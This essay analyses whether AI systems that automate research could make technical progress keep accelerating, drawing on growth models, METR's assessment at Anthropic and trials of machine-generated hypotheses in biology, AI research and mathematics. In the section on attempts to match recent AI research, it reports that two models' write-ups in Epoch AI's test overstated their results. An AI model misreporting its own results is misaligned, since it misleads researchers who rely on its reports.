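Some forecasters expect whole fields of research to proceed without waiting for people, with one AI system building on another's theorem, for example, before anyone has read it. They think the human bottlenecks are temporary and that the last one will be choosing what to try next. While people make that choice, their number and attention limit how much research machines can usefully do. Once a system can choose a test, run it and learn from the result, a laboratory can add researchers by adding computer chips, and technical progress can supply both the chips and better systems to run on them.

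AI companies are closest to this point. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

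### The condition for acceleration

A single invention, even one as important as the computer, usually raises output once without changing the growth rate. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that growth has still risen, from below 0.1 percent a year in the distant past to about 3 percent in recent decades, because people put far more effort into innovation. About 20 million people now work in research and development, which is, by the post's guess, a thousand times the effort of 2,000 years ago. Its best guess is that AI far beyond human experts would multiply today's effort by more than a hundred.

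A hundredfold increase would still speed up progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, research effort has to keep growing faster than research gets harder. Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort. Growth economists often write

new technology per year = A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ (phi) sets how much existing technology helps or hinders the next advance. If it is below 1, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain as technology improves. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. If machines do the research and better technology pays for more machines, R grows with A, say as A^k. Substituting this gives

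new technology per year = A^(φ + λk)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = A^(φ + λk − 1)

The growth rate rises over time only if φ + λk exceeds 1. At 1 it stays constant, and below 1 it falls. For human researchers k is roughly zero, because a richer society doesn't have more children. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth.

Clancy illustrates the difference by replacing the human inventors with machines. Each step still takes twice as much work as the last and multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten. If the economy can also build ten times as many machines after each step, the next step takes a fifth of the time. If one step takes a century, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and less than 1 year. The table applies the formula to Clancy's example, with λ at 1 and φ at about 0.7, and adds a case in which progress slows.

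| Growth in the number of machines at each step | k | φ + λk | Length of the next step, if the last took 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.7 | 20 years |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.3 | 50 years |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.88 | 133 years |

Taken literally, the first row implies that a civilisation would go from using all the sunlight that reaches its planet to using all the energy of its galaxy in under three months. Clancy points out that even light would take vastly longer to reach the edge of the galaxy. The acceleration lasts only until progress depends on something machines cannot speed up. Sustained acceleration also requires machines to perform every essential task, since partial automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

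### Software that improves software

Most of the research cycle in AI is software, whereas running the whole cycle in most other sciences would take robots, laboratories and a great deal of construction. An agent can write the code for a new training method, train a small model with it and read the score without handling any physical equipment. The gains also feed back into the research quickly, because an algorithm that halves the computation a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, asked whether automating AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates until it reaches superintelligence, even without more chips.

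Whether progress would accelerate depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If twice as efficient software supplies twice as much research effort (k = 1) and researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), then r equals 1 / (1 − φ), and progress accelerates if r is above 1. With r at 1.5, if one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. With r at 0.8, the next two take about 14 and 17 months, so progress slows even though machines do all the research.

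The best evidence about this loop comes from Anthropic, where staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked for eleven weeks this autumn. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

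Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw from the assessment. One is that AI will soon automate AI research completely, which Davidson now thinks much closer than before. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating, and here the update is only moderate. Davidson divides the loop into three links:

better models → more research labour → more research effort → better models

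The first link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large increase in labour. The last looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) began to work well. The middle link is more doubtful, since labour may add little without chips for experiments. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if there is no further acceleration.

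### Research taste as part of the loop

Davidson measures both the quantity and the quality of research labour, and counts research taste as part of quality. Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, much as the charging rig limits the battery team, so better taste speeds up progress by raising the share of experiments that give useful results.

A one-time improvement in how well models choose experiments would raise the pace of research only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models has to choose better than the last. If 2 percent of experiments now lead to an improvement, better choices can raise the number of improvements at most fiftyfold, because every experiment would then succeed. To go further, a system would have to choose experiments that lead to larger improvements or find ways to run more experiments with the same resources.

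Models have learned research taste more slowly than coding. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but developers find it harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example. In October, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, asked two leading models to invent a training method, and neither produced one as good as a method people had recently invented.

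More coding can have disappointing results without more taste in choosing what to build. A commenter on an analysis of Anthropic's productivity by Thomas Kwa of METR described testing more product ideas, and testing them faster, but finding good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI's agents seem to make few of the decisions about what research to do. Long Yue (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI Discloses Its "Internal RSI Progress" for the First Time*, writes that the company sorted its agents' work into categories and found that "deciding what to do" made up a tiny share of their output. That share is a weak measure of the agents' influence because OpenAI counted words and fragments of words, and an agent needs thousands of these to write a training program but perhaps a dozen to recommend abandoning one.

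AI research may still be a comparatively easy field for a model to learn to choose good experiments. A company can record every experiment its staff run, including the failures that never reach a journal, and a small experiment can give a result within hours, while the battery team waits weeks. A model trained on such records could learn which ideas work in small experiments, but those ideas might not work in large models, where each test requires many more chips.

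### Scarce computing power

The main objection to the software loop is that experiments need computing power, and better software doesn't produce more chips. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, one simple formula for the effort is

R = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by only 41 percent, and k falls from 1 to 0.5. In the example with r at 1.5, φ + λk then drops from 1.33 to 0.83. Successive doublings, which had been getting shorter, now lengthen from 12 months to about 13.5 and then 15. A tighter bottleneck would lengthen them further. Under the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones favours, with equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double the effort.

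Davidson replies that labour has already roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic even though computing power grew no faster than before, which a very strong bottleneck should have made impossible. METR also reported no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

A rough calculation suggests that the doubling is weaker evidence of continued acceleration than it seems. In mid-August, by Long's account, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, and Anthropic were similar, research labour would have risen about fourfold. Research would then be twice as fast under the square-root formula and 1.6 times as fast under the harmonic mean. METR's interval includes both results, but with r at 1.5,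 progress would not keep accelerating under either formula. Davidson accepts that computing power could still become a constraint later, and considers this the most plausible version of the objection.

A better reply is that more efficient software can increase the supply of experiments. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, that supply grows with technology, and k can return to 1. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models. But Davidson notes that some algorithms may show their value only at a larger scale than anyone has yet used. In that case, a fixed stock of chips would slow progress however efficiently the laboratory used it. Data could also run short, though Davidson argued in a September piece for Forethought that this would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

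### The length of tasks that models complete

Forecasts of full automation often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people and models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

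In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon measured at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

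Models make many small proposals during a long task. An agent debugging a complicated program has to decide which explanation to test after each failure, so a longer horizon is evidence of better choices within a fixed goal. But METR chose the goal and wrote the test of success. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real work it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing. METR also compares models with people new to a project, such as freelancers, rather than with researchers who have worked on it for years.

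The November update included some tasks that call for more judgement. One was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is much closer to proposing a research project. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Inside AI companies, the tasks that agents can reliably complete are much shorter than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of those results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of agents. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours, and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software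 that runs its models. The gap weakens any forecast that converts a benchmark horizon directly into a date for the automated researcher. It is weaker evidence against the trend itself, because performance on messy tasks could follow the same curve a year or two behind.

### Faster growth without runaway growth

AI could also raise growth substantially without meeting the condition for acceleration. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated that if American researchers adopted deep learning widely, productivity growth could nearly double. Their mechanism is investment. The supply of scientists depends on population, whereas a growing economy can keep buying more computers. The more research relies on computers, the more it gains from economic growth, and the more it adds to growth in return. Their model is

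new ideas per year = B × K^β × L^γ × A^φ

where K is the capital used in research, L is the number of scientists, A is the stock of ideas and B is a constant. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate

growth of ideas = population growth × (β + γ) / (1 − β − φ)

The economists illustrate their model with φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4. With these values, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts growth from 1.25 to 2 times the rate of population growth, and the growth rate rises without limit as β approaches 0.5. The economists exclude this by assuming that β + φ is less than 1. Because capital in the model grows with technology, this assumption is the opposite of the condition for acceleration, so they rule out a runaway loop before looking at any data.

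To estimate how much deep learning relies on capital, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks. They concluded that firms doing research this way would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering are now. Applying this to the whole country, they estimated that productivity would grow at 1.7 to 2 times its average rate over the past 70 years. Two vision tasks are very weak evidence about all of research, because a chemist with a large computing budget still needs someone to make the compound. The estimated gain also comes from having more computers, so scientists would get it even if they picked every experiment themselves.

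Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work broadly rather than from automating research. They don't dispute the value of new technology, but they argue that it needs infrastructure, tools and many kinds of labour, both to run the experiments and to spread the results. In their view, automating research and development alone, without increasing these other inputs, would raise output by much less than automating the rest of the economy's labour.

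Whether automating research or automating work broadly raises output more depends on the time period, as some invented figures show. If automated research raised productivity growth from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, output after ten years would be about 10 percent higher than otherwise. If broad automation doubled the effective workforce, and output rose by 0.6 percent for each 1 percent increase in labour, output would be 52 percent higher at once. The gains from automated research would take about 42 years to catch up. They would catch up much sooner if research accelerated, so Epoch AI's argument is strongest if it does not. Outside software, the two kinds of automation are also hard to separate, because a machine that runs the whole cycle in battery research must do physical work such as filling cells and repairing the charging rig.

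### Signs that a feedback loop has begun

In a loop, each gain shortens the wait for the next, so the doubling time has to keep falling. A doubled pace isn't enough to establish one, since a new training technique or a larger budget could have the same effect once. METR's public series doesn't yet show a continuing fall in the doubling time. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November, a doubling every 3.6 months, is also tenfold a year, so growth had neither slowed as predicted nor accelerated further.

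Unreleased models may give an earlier signal. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's internal models make that interpretation much less plausible. Yet METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A loop at Anthropic should raise the rate again over the next year or so, beyond the doubling that METR has already measured.

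The rise would also have to come from AI rather than extra chips. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, and OpenAI warned against crediting the agents with the whole increase. A laboratory could separate the two effects by tracking how much its models improve for each unit of computing power it uses for experiments.

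A test of whether AI systems can take over choosing experiments could adapt the design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for further training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had the same task, so the result measures how quickly people and models carry out a step that somebody else chose. A laboratory could repeat the trial with an open goal and equal computing budgets, with researchers choosing the experiments in one group and AI systems in the other. If the systems' choices produced at least as much progress, and the next generation's choices produced more, then choosing experiments, the last human step in the research cycle,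 would no longer limit its pace.

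## How good machine proposals prove when they are tested

The case that AI would speed up progress by choosing better experiments depends on machine proposals succeeding more often than the ones a laboratory would have tried anyway. The case for automated research depends on machines at least matching the people who now choose experiments. Someone who thinks that testing sets the pace can accept or reject either premise. Tests of whether machine proposals beat those of competent people are therefore the first evidence that can separate these views.

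Results differ by field. Models have solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades, but in AI research, people's ideas have mostly done better in tests than machines' ideas. Several machine proposals in biology have worked in the laboratory, but those trials don't establish whether a competent expert would have done worse, because they were too small or lacked the right comparison.

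### An unpublished answer in microbiology

In the best-known trial, Google's Co-Scientist answered a question that José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa had already settled in their laboratories. The question was about short stretches of DNA, here called islands, that sit in a bacterium's chromosome and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage packs its DNA into a shell, or capsid, and injects it through a tail, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. The team had found nearly identical islands in several species and wanted to know how the islands had crossed from one species to another. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team chose a question it had already explored when Google offered a trial.

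Within two days Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations. The first matched the team's own conclusion that the islands combine with the tails of various phages and so reach more kinds of bacteria. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, so he asked Google, which confirmed that the system had not seen his data. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had also held back its results while a patent was pending. The answer itself is therefore unlikely to have leaked.

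But much of the reasoning that led to the answer was already public. In January 2023, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, with Penadés as senior author, reported in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* that these islands build their own capsids and take only tails from phages. According to Horizons, Co-Scientist received Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in the introduction to the finished paper, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. The islands need only a tail and occur in many species, so perhaps their capsids can use tails from phages other than the one that activated them. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the capsids could use other phages' tails, but this was a much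 smaller step than the headlines implied.

The usual comparison of two days with ten years is misleading. Gottweis and colleagues start their timeline in 2015, when the team began to study the islands. The team spent much of the decade making discoveries that Co-Scientist received as background, and another part of it proving the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not attempt. A fairer comparison would measure the time from the 2023 paper to when the team first had the idea.

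The experiments also show that a laboratory could easily have dropped a correct proposal. When He and colleagues activated the islands in two bacterial strains, they saw a little transfer within each species and none between species. In the strain they examined most closely, the phage that activated the island had short tails, which don't fit the island's capsids. The capsids therefore left the cell filled with DNA but without tails, and couldn't infect anything. The team had to add tails from phages of another species to test whether the capsids would pick them up. They did, and the hybrid particles carried the island's DNA into other species. A group that tested the top-ranked proposal only in the first strain might have recorded a failure.

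The ranking is the most impressive part of the result, because a laboratory without the answer would probably have started with the explanation ranked first. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the other four explanations opened new lines of research in the two laboratories. But the trial covered only one question, which the team chose because it had an interesting answer. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper". Nobody gave ten other microbiologists the same documents and two days to work on the question. If eight of them had put borrowed tails first, the trial would show only that Co-Scientist reasons as well as a competent specialist.

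### Liver drugs chosen by an expert and a machine

Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's choices with his own in a search for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue that leads to cirrhosis. The search covered drugs that act on epigenomic modifiers, proteins that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Co-Scientist suggested three proteins to block, and Peltz picked two others after reviewing the literature. The team grew tiny clumps of human liver tissue from stem cells and gave each clump a drug together with a signalling protein that causes scarring. The cells that make collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope, so their brightness measured the scarring. A dye that marks cell nuclei showed whether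 the drug was also killing cells.

| Protein to block | Chosen by | Result in the liver tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Histone deacetylases | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three drugs tested blocked scarring |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in scarring, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction in scarring |

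Two of Co-Scientist's three choices worked, and neither of the expert's two did. This is the most direct comparison in biology, but five choices are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the five proteins had been divided at random, both good targets would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs). Even a perfect result, three out of three against none out of two, would occur by chance one time in ten, so the trial could not have met the usual 5 percent standard.

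The comparison may also have been uneven. Guan and colleagues describe Peltz's proteins as two "other" targets, which may mean he chose them after seeing Co-Scientist's list. If so, he could not have picked the targets on that list that worked. The comparison also included only one expert, and 12 of the paper's 21 authors work for Google's parent company.

The successful choices were not entirely new either. Vorinostat had already reduced liver scarring in rodents, although the paper states that nobody had considered it as a treatment for people. Peltz's choice of EZH2 had similar support, since drugs that block it had reduced scarring in two mouse models. Both Co-Scientist and Peltz had therefore proposed something that had worked in animals, but only Co-Scientist's proposal worked in the human tissue. Co-Scientist may have judged the animal evidence better, or the test may have missed the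 effect of blocking EZH2 because it depends on some process the tissue lacks. For example, the clumps of tissue contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases.

### Eye drugs and designed proteins

Robin's developers tested fifteen drugs for dry macular degeneration over two rounds, with no expert's list for comparison. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists KL001 as a second hit, besides the glaucoma drug ripasudil. FutureHouse (2025) also reports results in cells from human donors, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to one laboratory cell line.

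These successes are hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen in other ways help retinal cells. Robin's performance would look ordinary if a retina specialist's ten choices had included three hits, but much better if ten approved drugs picked at random had included none. The two rounds also weren't independent, because once one ROCK blocker had worked, a second was likely to work too. Getting cells in a dish to engulf fluorescent beads doesn't show that a drug would preserve anyone's sight, and as Nature Asia points out, a treatment would still have to pass animal tests and clinical trials.

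The largest set of designs came from OpenAI in November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the company's general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), so a laboratory would need to test about nine designs, on average, to find one that binds.

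The 11 percent hit rate includes the failures, which most announcements don't report. But hit rates in protein design depend heavily on the target. AlphaProteo, a specialised model from Google DeepMind in 2024, had rates between 9 and 88 percent on seven targets. Whether 11 percent is poor or excellent therefore depends on how hard the five targets were, and only testing a rival method on the same five would show that. Specialised models also helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the 11 percent is the result of GPT-6.2 and those models together. The contribution of GPT-6.2's own reasoning would be the difference between that figure and the specialised models' hit rate without it.

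### Research ideas before and after execution

In AI research, a Stanford group has measured how ideas fare before and after someone carries them out. The first half of this work is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2024 model. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language processing to write one research idea each, and had an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, scored the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, the machine's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the people's averaged 4.8.

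The human ideas were not the writers' best, since most writers came up with theirs on the spot for the study. A researcher would normally spend a year on an idea only if it still seemed good after weeks of scrutiny. The reviewers also judged written plans, before anyone knew whether any of them worked.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 specialists and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a person or the machine to carry out. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Once the ideas had been carried out, scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. On many measures, the human ideas ended up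 scoring higher.

The fall is better established than the final ranking, because there were only about twenty ideas on each side. One possible explanation for the fall is that a written plan can be fluent and unusual without showing reviewers that a much simpler method does just as well, or that the effect vanishes on a second dataset. Language models may be especially good at producing the qualities that reviewers can see. Random assignment strengthens the result, because the specialists couldn't choose the ideas they liked or put more effort into their own.

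The same gap could affect Co-Scientist's tournament and Robin's judge, which also compare written hypotheses. If it does, generating more candidates could make the problem worse, since the winner of a large tournament would be the hypothesis with the most appeal on paper. A developer could check this by testing some proposals from the top and some from the middle of a ranked list of a hundred, to see whether the top ones succeed more often.

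### Attempts to match recent research on AI

Newer models have done poorly when asked to match people's research on AI. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Two failures are consistent with a wide range of possible success rates. A system that succeeded 70 percent of the time would still fail twice in a row in 9 percent of such trials. The judges also knew their own answers and may have preferred them, although they were better placed than anyone to notice a shallow result. The trial's most useful finding is that the agents could carry out research steps but their results still fell short, which suggests that the difficulty lay in deciding what to do or in recognising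 what counted as an answer.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a laboratory that relied on them could have pursued the wrong method.

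Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so part of the original gap probably came from difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Trials of this kind go out of date because once people publish a method, later models can learn it in training, and the task no longer measures invention.

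The human standard in this test was unusually high because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded. Most researchers who try to improve training don't find anything as good, and if a hundred of them had received the same task and budget, their typical result might also have been a small fraction of that method's gain. The test shows that these models fell well short of a recent human success, but not how they compare with a competent researcher in an average week.

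### A proof that people had sought for decades

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a machine proposal that beat the experts. The problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins every house in a town. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the number of links roughly doubles the work. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices. Nobody had managed one without them. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close, with a running time proportional to

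number of links × α

where α is a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network anyone could build.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the extra factor in a paper of 23 November 2026. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with the model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The model chose the approach, which in a proof corresponds to choosing what to try.

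The human baseline here is stronger than in any of the biology trials, because some of the best people in the field had worked on the problem for decades and had strong incentives to solve it. The result is also a proof, so measurement noise can't explain it.

The proposal answered a theoretical question, but the practical gain is tiny because the old factor was never more than 4. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing the costs of links, though they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs already ran in linear time.

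Khanna and colleagues' paper records one success, but working out a hit rate would require knowing how many other open problems people had put to the same model without result. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 came closer to providing a hit rate because it counted failures too, though mathematicians chose the problems. They set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished, so that none could be in a model's training data, and allowed a week. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six, the best result, according to Google DeepMind.

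Comparisons in mathematics and AI research are also biased in opposite directions. Any machine that solves a famous open problem outperforms people, who have already failed to solve it. Epoch AI's training method was a target because people had already succeeded, so the models could at best match them. Neither comparison shows how machines and people would each do on a hundred problems picked without regard to who had solved them.

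### Successes without a denominator

People hear about proposals that worked much more often than about ones that didn't. Suppose a hundred laboratories each test three suggestions from a system whose true hit rate is 10 percent. Each laboratory has a 2.8 percent chance of seeing at least two successes, so about three of them will. If only those three publish, a reader will conclude that the system is right two-thirds of the time.

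Within a single study, a team can make the same mistake by asking a system many times and reporting the best list. Peltz's team seems to have avoided this. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* quotes the researchers as saying the paper's data came from "a single prompt". Using one prompt prevents a team from picking the best of several answers, but the result may still have been singled out from those of other laboratories that tried the system.

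Humans can also affect the results by choosing which proposals to test. In Co-Scientist's search for leukaemia drugs, oncologists picked five candidates from a list of thirty. Some of the five inhibited the growth of cancer cells in a dish, at concentrations a patient could tolerate. The success is partly due to the oncologists, and nobody can tell how much without testing some of the 25 drugs they passed over.

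A system could get a high hit rate by repeating ideas that other people have partly tested. It is therefore good practice to separate those ideas from new ones, as Gottweis and colleagues do with their leukaemia proposals. They distinguish drugs that already had some laboratory evidence behind them, such as binimetinib and pacritinib, from entirely new suggestions, such as KIRA6 and leflunomide. Overlap with published work is harder to detect when the pieces of an idea are in separate papers, as they were for the phage tails, or when a model learned a result in training and doesn't cite it.

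A proposal that overlaps with published work can still speed up research. The rodent studies of vorinostat were available to anyone, but people with fibrosis gained nothing from them while nobody followed them up. The time a proposal saves depends on how soon someone would have tested the idea without the machine. It saves a month if a rival laboratory would have tried the idea next month, but might save another ten years if the idea had been in the literature for ten years with nobody working on it. Trials don't measure this directly, but the age of the evidence behind a proposal roughly indicates it.

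### Cheap and costly validation

The cost of a test largely determines how good a proposal has to be. If tests run one after another and each has the same chance of success, then on average

time to a success = time per test / hit rate

A system that is right once in a thousand attempts needs about 17 minutes to find a correct answer if a computer can check each attempt in a second. If each test takes a month, the system needs 83 years, while an expert who is right once in five attempts needs five months. Many attempts can therefore make up for poor judgement in mathematics and program search, where checking is fast, but not in biology, where tests are slow.

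*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast and adds that each biomedical test gives only part of the answer. The review describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis as still "often anecdotal".

This explains why the record is so much better in mathematics, even if models understand mathematics no better than biology. A model may make hundreds of bad attempts at a proof without anyone seeing them, and the one that survives checking is as good as if it had been the first. But a bad attempt in Peltz's laboratory uses up weeks of tissue culture. A developer could therefore raise output in mathematics just by running the model more, while raising it in biology requires the top few proposals to be better.

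AI research falls in between. A small training run may take only hours and returns a score, but the models in Epoch AI's test still did badly, so fast tests evidently aren't enough. One possible reason is that training scores are noisy and depend on many settings, so a model can treat a lucky run as an improvement and build on it. Checking a formal proof by computer involves no such noise. Each experiment also costs money, which rules out the millions of attempts that a program search can make.

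### A fair trial of hit rates

The battery team could run a trial that avoids most of these problems. Before anyone asks the system, the team would write down questions that represent its normal work, including dull ones and ones that may have no good answer. It would also define success in advance, for example as at least 80 percent of room-temperature capacity at minus 20 degrees and no swelling in summer heat.

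Next, a group of chemists and the system would each receive the same documents and restrictions, and submit equally long ranked lists for every question. The chemists need enough time and a reason to do well, because the comparison should be with the ideas they would really test. A third list would come from chemists who use the system, since most laboratories would work that way. A fourth, drawn at random from formulations that a chemist would consider reasonable, would measure how easy the questions are. Nobody could change a list after submitting it.

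If two lists contain the same formulation, the team would test it once and credit both. A librarian would search for earlier publications of every proposal so that the team could report new and known ideas separately. The technicians would fill and test the cells in random order, labeled only by code number, since someone who expects the machine to fail might give up on its cells too early. The team would publish every result.

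Such a trial needs far more tests than any of the biology studies had. The table shows roughly how many formulations the team would have to test from each list to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two lists, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The last column assumes the laboratory tests 40 formulations a month and compares only two lists.

| Hit rate of the chemists | Hit rate of the system | Tests per list | Length of the trial |
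|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 22 months |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 10 months |
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 4 months |
| 5% | 50% | 15 | Less than a month |

Testing would quickly show whether a system was ten times as good as the chemists. No such result has appeared in biology, which is weak evidence that the advantage is smaller. A system that only doubled the hit rate would still be extremely valuable, but the battery team would need almost two years to be confident of the improvement.

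Similar proposals make the trial longer still. If a list contains ten variations on one additive, they will tend to succeed or fail together, as Robin's two ROCK blockers did. Statisticians multiply the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of proposals in a list and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten proposals and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 435 tests become about 1,220. More questions with fewer proposals each would therefore be a better use of the charging rig than a few questions with long lists.

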